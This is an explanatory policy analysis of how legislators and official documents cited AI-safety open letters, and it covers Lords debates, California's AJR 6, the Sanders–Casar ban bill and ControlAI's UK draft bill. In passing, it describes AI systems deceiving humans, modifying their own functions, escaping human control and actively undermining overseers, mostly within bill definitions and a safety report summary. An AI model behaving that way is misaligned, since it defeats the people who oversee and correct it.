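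Supporters responded to claims of impracticality by citing earlier treaties. Hunt pointed to a nuclear treaty agreed in the 1980s, during the Cold War, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 percent of countries have ratified. Foster added that Hinton had recently recommended the chemical weapons ban as a template. Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts substances that damage the ozone layer, and said that every country had signed it within two years, although ratification by every country took until 2009.

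The corrected date weakens the comparison, but it still partly holds, since the protocol came into force in 1989 without waiting for every country to join. A bigger difficulty is that these treaties dealt with weapons and chemicals that already existed, so negotiators knew what they were restricting and inspectors knew what to look for. A treaty on superintelligence would have to define a system that nobody has built and decide when ordinary research becomes forbidden development.

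Hunt's other example avoids this problem. In the 1980s a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. Scientists could then keep embryos alive for only about two days, so the limit came before the technology. However, it applied only to British researchers and did not depend on rival countries agreeing to it. Hunt had borrowed the example from Baroness Harding, a Conservative, who used it to argue for a commission on AI. In a debate that June, Harding said that banning AI would be "a really bad idea".

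### What the ministers answered

Lord Leong replied for the government on 8 January and dealt mainly with the MI5 warning in Fairfax's question. He said it was about responsibility, "not regarding panic or science fiction scenarios", and that AI had to remain within human control. He added that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and planned to distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He said most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the existing regulators of health, finance and other sectors. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass.

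Leong mentioned none of the statements. When he told the committee that Goldsmith was "absolutely right", he was referring to the advantages that AI brings, not to the two letters. He had promised to write to peers whose questions he lacked time to answer, so he may have replied more fully in correspondence.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government on 29 January without using the word "moratorium", the subject of the debate. She repeated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use, praised the AI Security Institute and listed the international bodies in which Britain takes part. She added that becoming a global leader in AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". She responded to Foster by name about cyberattacks but did not address the statement or the request for a prohibition.

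Her closing argument implies that the government did not want a halt, but she did not say so. Neither minister took a position on any of the four statements, so their replies do not count as rejections. The replies are better evidence that a minister can complete a debate without addressing an open letter that a backbencher has quoted.

On 30 March 2023, a member of the House of Commons submitted a written question asking whether the science department would respond to the pause letter, which the question cited by its full title. Paul Scully, then a junior minister, replied on 17 April (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He observed that people had questioned some of the signatures and that researchers whose work the letter cited had reportedly raised concerns. He then said that the government's plans, which included a central team to monitor AI risks, were "aligned with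 the calls to action in FLI's letter".

The comparison has some basis, since the letter calls for better oversight, but it leaves out the pause. The letter could not have prompted the plans, because they appeared in a policy paper published on 29 March, the day the letter was released, although the letter bears an earlier date. Scully's use of the letter was clearly symbolic, since he cited it to support a policy the government already had.

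On the same day, a peer asked the Foreign Office whether it would work through the UN Security Council "to pause the development of advanced AI for six months". The question, which appears on Parallel Parliament's other page titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also cited the letter by title. In its answer, the government agreed that a collaborative approach with international partners was essential but did not mention the Security Council. It said in both replies that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". This is true of the letter's request to AI labs, but not of its fallback request for a government moratorium.

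Each question and each reply counts as one citation, so these two exchanges contribute four named citations. The British government engaged with the pause letter more directly in these few paragraphs than in two debates on superintelligence in 2026, but it avoided saying whether a pause was a good idea.

In September 2023, Benkstein, Schmidt and colleagues from the AfD, a far-right opposition party, asked the German government twelve questions about the European Union's AI Act. They submitted the questions in *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, under a procedure that obliges the government to answer in writing. The introduction summarised the pause letter as a call by numerous computer scientists for a moratorium on research into large AI models, and linked to the letter. Question 3 asked whether the government knew of the proposal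 and shared the worry behind it and, if so, whether it considered a moratorium suitable and whether one could be enforced worldwide.

The Bundestag published the government's two-sentence answer under the same title in November, seven months after the letter's release. The government said that it had known of the proposal since late March and that discussion of it seemed to have subsided. It did not address the worry, whether a moratorium was suitable or how it would be enforced.

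The AfD's stance was neutral at most. In another question, it suggested that the real risk for Germany was that the United States and China would dominate the market if Germany failed to invest. The exchange adds two citations, one by the AfD and one by the government. The government's answer also reprints the questions in full, so a simple search would count the AfD's citation twice.

### Citing the pause letter in support of other measures

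Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of Austria's National Council, was among the first legislators to cite the pause letter. Zorba (2023) told the chamber on 30 March 2023 that an open letter had appeared "only yesterday", with signatures from Musk and Wozniak, and that it asked the world to press the pause button. Goldsmith named the same two signatories in London almost three years later. Neither man gave the letter's title, and both relied on the famous names to identify it.

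Zorba spoke for a motion to commission a study of where Austria already used AI like ChatGPT and how it might change consumer behaviour. He did not ask for a pause. A committee had already backed the motion by a broad majority, almost certainly before the letter was published. Zorba used the letter as a topical reason to take AI seriously, but the study would have gone ahead without it. He also said that ChatGPT had written parts of his speech.

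Twelve members of the European Parliament had more power to act on the letter, because they were negotiating the AI Act. They came from five political groups and included the two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei. On 17 April 2023 they published their own letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, which mentioned the Future of Life Institute's request for a six-month moratorium. They shared "some of the concerns" in the institute's letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements".

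The members then declared their agreement with what they called the pause letter's "core message", that powerful AI needed significant political attention. Few readers would summarise the letter that way, and the members left out the pause. Days earlier, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) had reported that the Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium. The members instead asked for rules on foundation models, the large general systems on which developers build other products, and for a global summit convened by Joe Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The Jerusalem Post led its report with the summit.

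Despite its title, the document was issued by its twelve signatories on their own behalf, not by the European Parliament, so it falls outside the count of official documents. It is still unusually informative, because the people who wrote it could put their proposals into law. In June 2023, the Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act with a new article on foundation models. But the member states had already included general-purpose AI in their negotiating position in December 2022, more than three months before the pause letter, so the letter at most added urgency to work already under way.

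### ControlAI's campaign among parliamentarians

In the January debates, four peers thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Fairfax thanked it for helping him prepare his speech, Ritchie mentioned "helpful briefings" by its policy advisers, and Hunt and Foster thanked it for its support. All but Hunt are among the five peers who cited a statement.

There is nothing improper about this, and British peers, who have few staff, regularly rely on outside briefings. But citations of an open letter by three peers from different parties are weaker evidence that it had spread widely in Parliament if the same campaign helped them all than if each came across it independently. They might only show that the campaign was good at briefing. It is unclear from the thanks who chose the quotations, and Goldsmith, who made the only citation of the pause letter,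 did not mention ControlAI.

The campaign's number of supporters is clearer than its aims, which two sources describe differently. Clement-Jones said in January 2026 that more than 100 parliamentarians supported it. He listed its proposals as a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports more than 125 supporters by July and describes the campaign as one for official recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

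Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the group, told Ahmed that success would mean recognition of the threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in developing AI. These views are compatible, but a lawmaker who joined to have a threat recognised has not necessarily backed a ban.

Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, gave a third description of ControlAI's campaign in a debate on 4 June 2026 about a general AI bill. He declared "an interest of sorts" as one of more than 100 parliamentarians in a campaign to raise awareness of superintelligence and secure binding regulation of the most powerful models. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he did not mention a ban, and no peer cited any of the four statements. Joining the campaign therefore does not count as citing the Superintelligence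 Statement, and neither would signing the statement itself.

ControlAI also has a more specific statement for its Canadian campaign, which asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Its signatories include Liberal, Conservative and independent MPs, seven senators, and Martin Champoux on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The statement refers to warnings by Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs and compares the risk to nuclear war, which echoes the extinction statement. Although MPs and senators signed it, it is a campaign document, not a parliamentary record.

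Most of the British questions about superintelligence since the Superintelligence Statement's launch have not cited an open letter. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that on 24 October 2025, two days after the launch, a peer asked whether the government had assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security. A question of 3 December, also on Parallel Parliament, asked about the risks more generally. Neither cites a statement, and the government answered both with the same stock sentence, which said that there was considerable debate about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". Another question, which the government answered in December according to Parallel Parliament, borrowed the wording of the MI5 warning.

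Berger asked ministers on 3 February 2026 when they expected superintelligence to arrive and what it would mean for the country. In the exchange, as published on Parallel Parliament (2026), she quoted the head of the International Monetary Fund but none of the four statements. Leong said that the AI Security Institute tested models "against clear red lines", such as self-replication and deception, but he was not referring to the Red Lines call. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ten peers discussed AI legislation on 16 July without citing any of the statements, and the minister again defended regulating AI sector by sector.

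Peers seem to have found the MI5 warning more useful than the open letters because it was recent and came from a serving British official, a source a minister could hardly question. Further citations of the statements may appear in longer debates, including the Commons debate of 29 June 2023 (StreetGuide, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), the Lords debate of 24 July 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2023) and the MPs' debate on AI safety of 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

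## Bills, resolutions and the reasons they give

In May 2023, a member of the California State Assembly turned most of the pause letter into a resolution that did not mention it. The resolution died in committee. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London put forward bills to ban superintelligence outright. Neither the American sponsors' summary nor the campaign draft behind the British bill cites the Superintelligence Statement, which had called for a prohibition eleven months earlier. These measures add almost no citations, but they come closer than any speech to doing what the statements call for.

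### Three ways into a bill

A sponsor presenting a bill can cite a statement in a speech, a press release or, in New York, the memorandum that legislators file to explain each bill. Such remarks are not part of the law, but American judges sometimes consult them when a statute is unclear. Under the House of Lords' 1992 decision in Pepper v Hart, British judges may do so only if the statute is ambiguous or obscure and the words come from a minister or the bill's promoter. A passing mention of an open letter would rarely help a court interpret a statute.

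A citation in the findings has more standing, because the chamber votes on the findings along with the rest of the text. Such citations are possible mainly in the United States, where resolutions open with "whereas" clauses, or recitals, that serve the same purpose as findings. Modern British bills seldom have a preamble, so the sponsor's reasons usually appear in speeches and explanatory notes.

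The third route is the operative text, the part that commands, forbids or urges something. A bill can adopt a statement's demand there, which makes the demand binding if the bill passes, but the bill counts as a citation only if it credits the source. A resolution can also adopt a demand there, but with much less force, since a state legislature can only urge the federal government to act.

### California's copy of the pause letter

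Bill Essayli, a Republican, introduced Assembly Joint Resolution 6 (AJR 6) on 4 May 2023, six weeks after the date on the pause letter. Its ten recitals follow the letter almost paragraph by paragraph and mostly word for word, from the "out-of-control race" between AI labs to the closing hope for "a long AI summer". The text is available from the news organisation CalMatters (2023).

The resolution keeps a first-person passage from the letter. The letter quotes OpenAI's view that independent review of future systems might become important at some point, then adds, "We agree. That point is now." The "we" in the letter means the signatories, but in the resolution it would have meant the California legislature.

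The operative clause departs further from the letter. It urges the United States government to impose "an immediate moratorium" of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A government moratorium, the letter's fallback, is the resolution's only request. The resolution also omits the requirement that a pause be verifiable and cover every key developer. This left it open to the objection Senator Rounds had raised two weeks earlier, that other countries would carry on.

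Bill Essayli's publicity went further than the resolution. In his office's *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), he said the resolution called on the government to "immediately pause AI development for at least 6 months". Its operative clause covers only the training of systems beyond GPT-4. The resolution leaves out few passages from the letter, but one of them is the sentence explaining that the letter does not seek a pause on AI development in general.

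On 11 May the Assembly referred AJR 6 to its privacy and consumer protection committee, which is the last action on record. Plural Policy's *AJR 6* (2023), a page on a legislative tracking site, shows one sponsor and no votes. If adopted, the resolution would have had no legal effect beyond sending copies to the president, congressional leaders and California's members of Congress.

AJR 6 does not count as a citation of the pause letter, because it borrows the letter's wording without identifying it. The copying is still better evidence that the letter shaped an official text than any of the speeches already counted. It shows that Essayli drew on the letter in drafting the resolution, but not that the letter changed his mind. The Assembly never voted on the resolution.

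The resolution does name OpenAI's statement on artificial general intelligence and the Asilomar AI Principles, both of which the letter also names. The principles are 23 guidelines from a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in 2017. Another California resolution of 2023, ACR 96, expresses the legislature's support for them as "guiding values". According to CalMatters (2023), it had reached the state Senate by 15 August, so it got further than AJR 6. One of its recitals sets out the principle that developers should build superintelligence only to benefit everyone, not a single country or organisation, and in line with widely shared ethical values. Legislators could endorse that without asking any company to stop work, which may explain why ACR 96 got further, but two resolutions are too few to establish a pattern.

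AJR 6 is also a poor guide to state legislatures in general. California's later bills SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's later RAISE Act dealt with the safety of the largest AI models. Their findings and sponsors' memoranda still need checking for citations, as do state measures on superintelligence from 2025 and 2026. The count currently includes nothing from these documents, but they may cite statements.

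### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sources differ on when Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the date as Thursday 3 September, but a press release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming".

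The bill was announced on 3 September, and its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it that afternoon as still unnumbered. Congress numbers a bill on introduction, so the formal introduction came on 23 September at the earliest. The 3 September release calls the bill both the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, so a search for one name may miss documents that use the other.

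The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The pause provision resembles the pause letter, which also called for governments to step in and create new regulators. The letter set a minimum of six months, but the length of the bill's pause would depend on how quickly Congress and the president could staff the regulator and get its rules written.

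*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

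The first test is closer to AGI and much easier to meet than the description in the Superintelligence Statement's introductory note, because a system need only match people, not outperform them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does, the summary, read literally, would permanently ban a model already in use. In his post that day, Sanders described superintelligence more narrowly, as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" and able to operate beyond human control.

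The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a fair criticism of the bill's title, which suggests that the bill concerns only future systems. It is a weaker criticism of the bill's purpose, since sponsors who think today's models are already escaping control may well want to restrict them.

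A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, with advice from a board of experts. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it publicly. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

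Neither the release of 3 September nor the summary cites any of the four statements. The summary covers only what the bill would do, so the bill's findings may still cite one. The release bases its case for the bill on recent incidents involving AI agents and on the companies' own promises. It quotes Meta's commitment to "stop development", and a similar one by OpenAI, if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. It also quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors say the bill would hold the companies to these commitments.

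An open letter would have made a weaker argument for this purpose, because a company can dismiss a letter signed by its critics more easily than its own published policy. Hunt had chosen similar sources in the House of Lords that January.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, notes that in the week before the unveiling Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser, who had signed the statement. Sanders had already announced the bill by then, so the conference cannot explain his decision to propose it.

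The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on getting one. Rounds misread the pause letter when he asked about the United States slowing down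 alone, but his question is therefore a fair one to ask about this bill.

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", though the bill would make the ban permanent.

### The British bill that ControlAI drafted

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it for that day as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbencher make a short speech arguing for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the work. ControlAI published the bill the day before Sobel introduced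 it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

ControlAI's draft has a slightly different title, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and its contents could also differ from any version that Parliament prints. According to Parallel Parliament, a bill at this stage has a short title and a long title, but its sponsor may not yet have submitted a full text. The draft is still the best guide to what Sobel proposed, because its long title almost exactly matches the purpose quoted in Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

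ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on a comparison with human intelligence, so it could exclude a system that outperforms every human at mathematics and include a much narrower one built to disable the army's communications.

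ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a similar, earlier amendment by Sobel that defined superintelligence partly by its ability to "autonomously compromise national security" and escape human oversight.

Intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would have to order the forfeiture of the model and the equipment used to build it. The same penalties would apply to work on automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the development of other AI systems without human approval at each stage. The draft treats such research as an "accelerant" that would make superintelligence more likely.

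The draft also lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer ignored that risk or took it unreasonably. Training a more capable general model could easily improve the model's hacking ability, so the bill might discourage much ordinary development in Britain.

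The Home Secretary would enforce the law through inspections, orders to suspend work and emergency directions lasting up to six months at a time. That limit resembles the pause letter's six-month term, but the draft does not refer to the letter and uses six-month periods throughout for reports and plans. The draft also has errors that Parliament would need to correct. For example, it sets a penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9), and section 13(7) sets out when the government must review its risk assessment.

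The draft would apply only to work done at least partly in Britain, so it would not cover most of the leading American companies' development. To address this, it would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Critics of Hunt's proposed moratorium had worried that some countries would cheat, and the draft says that any treaty should include inspections and ways to induce other states to join.

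The draft has a purposes section but no findings, and it cites none of the four statements. In a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel wrote that he had recently signed an open letter proposing an international prohibition on superintelligence "for the foreseeable future". He did not name the letter, but the date and the demand suggest it was the Superintelligence Statement, which had appeared two months earlier. He also quoted the extinction statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. LabourList is a news site, so neither reference counts as a citation in an official document.

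By July 2026, Sobel's reasons had moved towards security. He wrote in PoliticsHome, a political news site, that the government should treat superintelligence as a national security priority and put AI safety on the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. His speech of 8 September will be in Hansard, and any reference in it to a pause or ban statement would add to the citations counted so far.

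### What the bills changed in the statement's demand

| | Superintelligence Statement | Sanders and Casar bill | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities banned | Development | Development and deployment | Development, deployment and operation; also automated AI research |
| Meaning of superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (introductory note) | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Could seriously damage UK security by overcoming or evading the state |
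| When the ban ends | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | No end date | No end date |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Home Secretary |
| Maximum prison term | Not specified | 20 years | Life |
| Action abroad | Not specified | Seek agreements and use export controls | Seek a worldwide treaty |

The biggest change is that both bills omit the statement's two conditions. Stuart Russell could deny that the statement was a ban in the usual sense because of those conditions, but he could hardly say the same of either bill. Sobel had already dropped them in his LabourList article, replacing them with "the foreseeable future".

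There are practical reasons to leave out the statement's conditions on scientific consensus and public support. A court would need to know how many scientists make a consensus and who measures public support, and the statement specifies neither. The sponsors could have let a regulator decide when the conditions were met, but AI companies would then have had an obvious target to lobby.

Congress or Parliament could also repeal a "permanent" ban after enacting it. A repeal vote would be a rough test of public support, but legislators would not have to wait for scientific consensus. In that respect, a future majority could lift either ban more easily than the statement would allow.

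A supporter of the statement could therefore oppose both bills. They might object to the American definition, which could cover AI no more capable than people, or to the lack of any route to lawful development. A legislator might also support ControlAI's draft purely on security grounds, without caring about public buy-in, so support for these bills should not be counted as support for the statement.

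The wording gives little reason to think that either text was based on the Superintelligence Statement. AJR 6 repeats whole sentences from the pause letter, but these two texts share only a general demand with the statement, and their definitions differ from its introductory note and from each other. ControlAI had its own campaign and list of proposals. The statement may have made a ban easier to propose by showing that prominent people supported one, but neither text contains evidence of that.

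### The letter to Burnham and the second reading

Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. ControlAI published their letter, dated 11 September 2026. According to Stan, who credits the Guardian with the first report, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" and pursue an international agreement.

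Two of the signatories, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, had cited statements in the Lords that January. By signing the new letter, they went from citing a general demand to supporting a particular bill. The letter is a campaign document, so their signatures do not count as citations in official documents.

Far fewer parliamentarians signed the letter than supported ControlAI's wider campaign. Some of those supporters may have had too little time to sign, and others may never have wanted a ban.

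On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. A week later, Stan reported that the government did not consider the bill the right approach. In January, two ministers had replied to debates on superintelligence without saying whether they opposed a halt. It is harder for ministers to avoid taking a position on a bill, because the government has to decide whether to support it.

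Burnham accepted part of the argument when he acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He was answering a question from the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's AI testing institute. His answer is evidence that he was concerned about AI, but not that the letter or the bill had changed government policy.

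The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. UK Parliament's agenda listed it twelfth among 28 private members' bills. The Commons debates such bills on certain Fridays between 9.30am and 2.30pm, and often gets through only two or three. When time runs out, a single objection stops a remaining bill from advancing that day.

The agenda does not record the outcome, but a debate on the twelfth bill would have been very unusual, and the government had strong reasons to object to the bill passing without debate. On 4 December, the next private members' Friday with business listed by UK Parliament, 28 bills were awaiting a second reading on the agenda, and Sobel's was not among them.

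## Reports by committees, research services and international bodies

Legislators get much of their background on AI from parliamentary libraries, research services and committee reports. Staff write briefings to explain a debate to members of every party, so a briefing that quotes the pause letter normally reports the signatories' demands without endorsing them. International bodies are freer to take a position because they often promote policies of their own.

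Two of the seven documents in the table cite the pause letter. The other five cite none of the four statements in their main text. CRS is the Congressional Research Service, which works for the United States Congress.

| Document | Statement cited | Where, and for what purpose | Recommendation that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO press release, March 2023 | Pause letter | Opening sentence, to introduce UNESCO's ethics framework | Governments should implement the framework |
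| CRS brief on generative AI, June 2023 | None | – | None |
| Lords Library briefing, July 2023 | Pause letter | Body, as one of two calls for faster regulation | None |
| CRS overview of AI, August 2023 | None | – | None |
| CRS brief on generative AI, updated April 2025 | None | – | None |
| CRS report on regulating AI, June 2025 | None | A footnote cites the Future of Life Institute on another subject | None |
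| Lords Library briefing for the debate of 8 January 2026 | None | The body describes ControlAI's call for a ban | None |

### What a committee can do that a briefing cannot

Members of a select committee agree on its recommendations, and the government normally has to respond. In January 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised a plan to let AI developers mine copyrighted works for any purpose, and wanted the Intellectual Property Office to pause it "immediately". Ministers then dropped the plan, citing "additional evidence" of its effect on the creative industries, according to a briefing by the House of Lords Library (2023).

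That pause concerned copyright law and came two months before the pause letter, so it is another false match in a keyword search. The request also shows the advantage of a committee, because members asked for one specific thing from an office that could do it, and ministers had to answer them.

The count includes nothing from two later committee reports that still need checking for citations, the Commons science committee's 2023 interim report on AI governance and the Lords communications committee's 2024 report on large language models. The Lords committee announced its inquiry on 7 July 2023 in UK Parliament's *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), where it noted "growing excitement and concern" about the models and asked for evidence. The pause letter may therefore appear in the submissions as well as in the report. A citation in the report's conclusions would express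 the committee's own view, but a mention that only summarised what witnesses said would not.

### What the July 2023 briefing left out of the pause letter

The Lords Library published its briefing on 18 July 2023, six days before a debate on advanced AI. The briefing has a subsection on the pause letter under the heading of calls for rapid regulation. The only other call with its own subsection came from a report by Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader. They wanted a national laboratory for AI safety and more publicly owned computing capacity.

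The subsection describes the letter's request as a pause of at least six months on creating "giant" AIs. It lists well-known signatories and identifies the Future of Life Institute as the letter's coordinator, which makes this a named citation. Its figure of more than 1,000 signatories dates from the letter's first week.

Library staff quoted the letter at length, but their longest extract ends with "That point is now", just before the demand for a pause. They did not tell peers in the subsection that the pause was supposed to be verifiable, or that the letter's fallback was a government moratorium. The second omission is odd in a document for legislators, because the moratorium was the part of the demand that governments could carry out.

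Both omissions make the objection that follows look stronger. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, argued that the result would be an "asymmetrical pause", since bad actors would ignore it and gain an advantage. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said nobody could be certain of universal compliance "when the rewards for breaking an embargo are so rich". A reader who knew about the verification requirement would at least see that the letter took the risk of cheating into account.

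The letter does not explain how anyone would detect a violation. The Library briefing lists seven proposals from a companion paper by the Institute, and one of them, regulating access to computing power, might help a government detect a secret training run. The briefing does not connect this proposal to BCS's objection. It also describes BCS's ideas, which include clear labelling, professional registration and supervised testing, but makes no recommendations of its own.

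The briefing's section on calls for regulation does not mention the extinction statement, which had been published seven weeks earlier. For the section on risks, staff relied on a *Forbes* website article by the futurist Bernard Marr, which lists 15 dangers, the last being existential risk.

Lord Skidelsky added one named citation of the letter in the debate for which the briefing was prepared, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He gave the letter's exact date and quoted its warning about "human-competitive intelligence", neither of which is in the Library's account. He also called the pause "a Government-imposed moratorium", which combines the letter's main request with the fallback that the Library left out. He must have had another source, even if he also read the briefing.

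### The briefing for January 2026

Peers cited three of the four statements in the debate of 8 January 2026. The House of Lords Library had cited none of them in its briefing, so the quotations must have come from elsewhere. ControlAI may have supplied them, since some speakers thanked it for its help, but peers could also have found the texts themselves.

The briefing does describe ControlAI's call for a ban on superintelligence, in a section on proposals from outside organisations. Its sources include an article that Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, published in *Time* a week after the Superintelligence Statement's launch. A footnote to a sentence about whether superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence cites the article again, alongside one in *The Economist* whose authors thought such fears were overdone.

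Research staff typically handle a disputed claim with this kind of pairing, noting the disagreement and citing one source on each side. An open letter could have served equally well as the first source, but ControlAI was probably more relevant to a briefing for peers because it had many supporters in Parliament.

The Center for AI Safety gets more space than ControlAI, but for a 2023 paper on catastrophic risks rather than the extinction statement. The paper proposes an international off switch for AI systems that escape human control, and legal liability for cloud-computing companies that host them. The extinction statement proposes no measures, so it would have been of little use in a section on recommendations. Naming the Center alone does not count as citing the statement.

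The briefing also summarises a report on losing control of AI that the government had commissioned from RAND. RAND advises on how to detect this, when to raise the alarm and how to contain the damage. A government that does not intend to stop AI development could still use all of this advice.

Library staff relied most on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which appears in ten of the briefing's 44 notes. The 30 countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the report. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The briefing uses the report to explain how people might lose control of AI, either passively, by trusting automated decisions too much, or actively, if an AI system worked to undermine their control.

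A signatory's work therefore reached peers through a document that their own government had helped to commission, and a count of citations would not show this. The route has a drawback for campaigners. The *International AI Safety Report* assesses scientific evidence and does not recommend policies, so peers could learn about the danger from it but would not find the demand for a halt there. The 2025 and 2026 editions still need checking for citations of the statements.

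### Four American reports by one analyst

The Congressional Research Service is a nonpartisan staff that serves the members and committees of Congress. Its June 2023 brief, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, appeared ten days after the extinction statement and less than three months after the pause letter, but cites neither. The brief mentions "the race by companies to develop ever-more powerful models", which is close to the pause letter's description of a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds". But many people were talking about a race that spring, so the phrase is not a clear reference to the letter.

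The brief covers whether Congress should restrict the use of generative AI in risky settings, such as mental health therapy. This differs from the pause letter, which was about training rather than deployment.

The Congressional Research Service published a longer overview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two months later. Its section on views about regulation omits the pause letter, although the letter would have fit there. The section quotes a report by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which was published in the same month as the letter and warned that a failure to regulate AI would harm the economy. It also mentions Google's recommendations and the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made to the White House in July. The omission of the letter therefore cannot be due to a general policy of ignoring advocacy.

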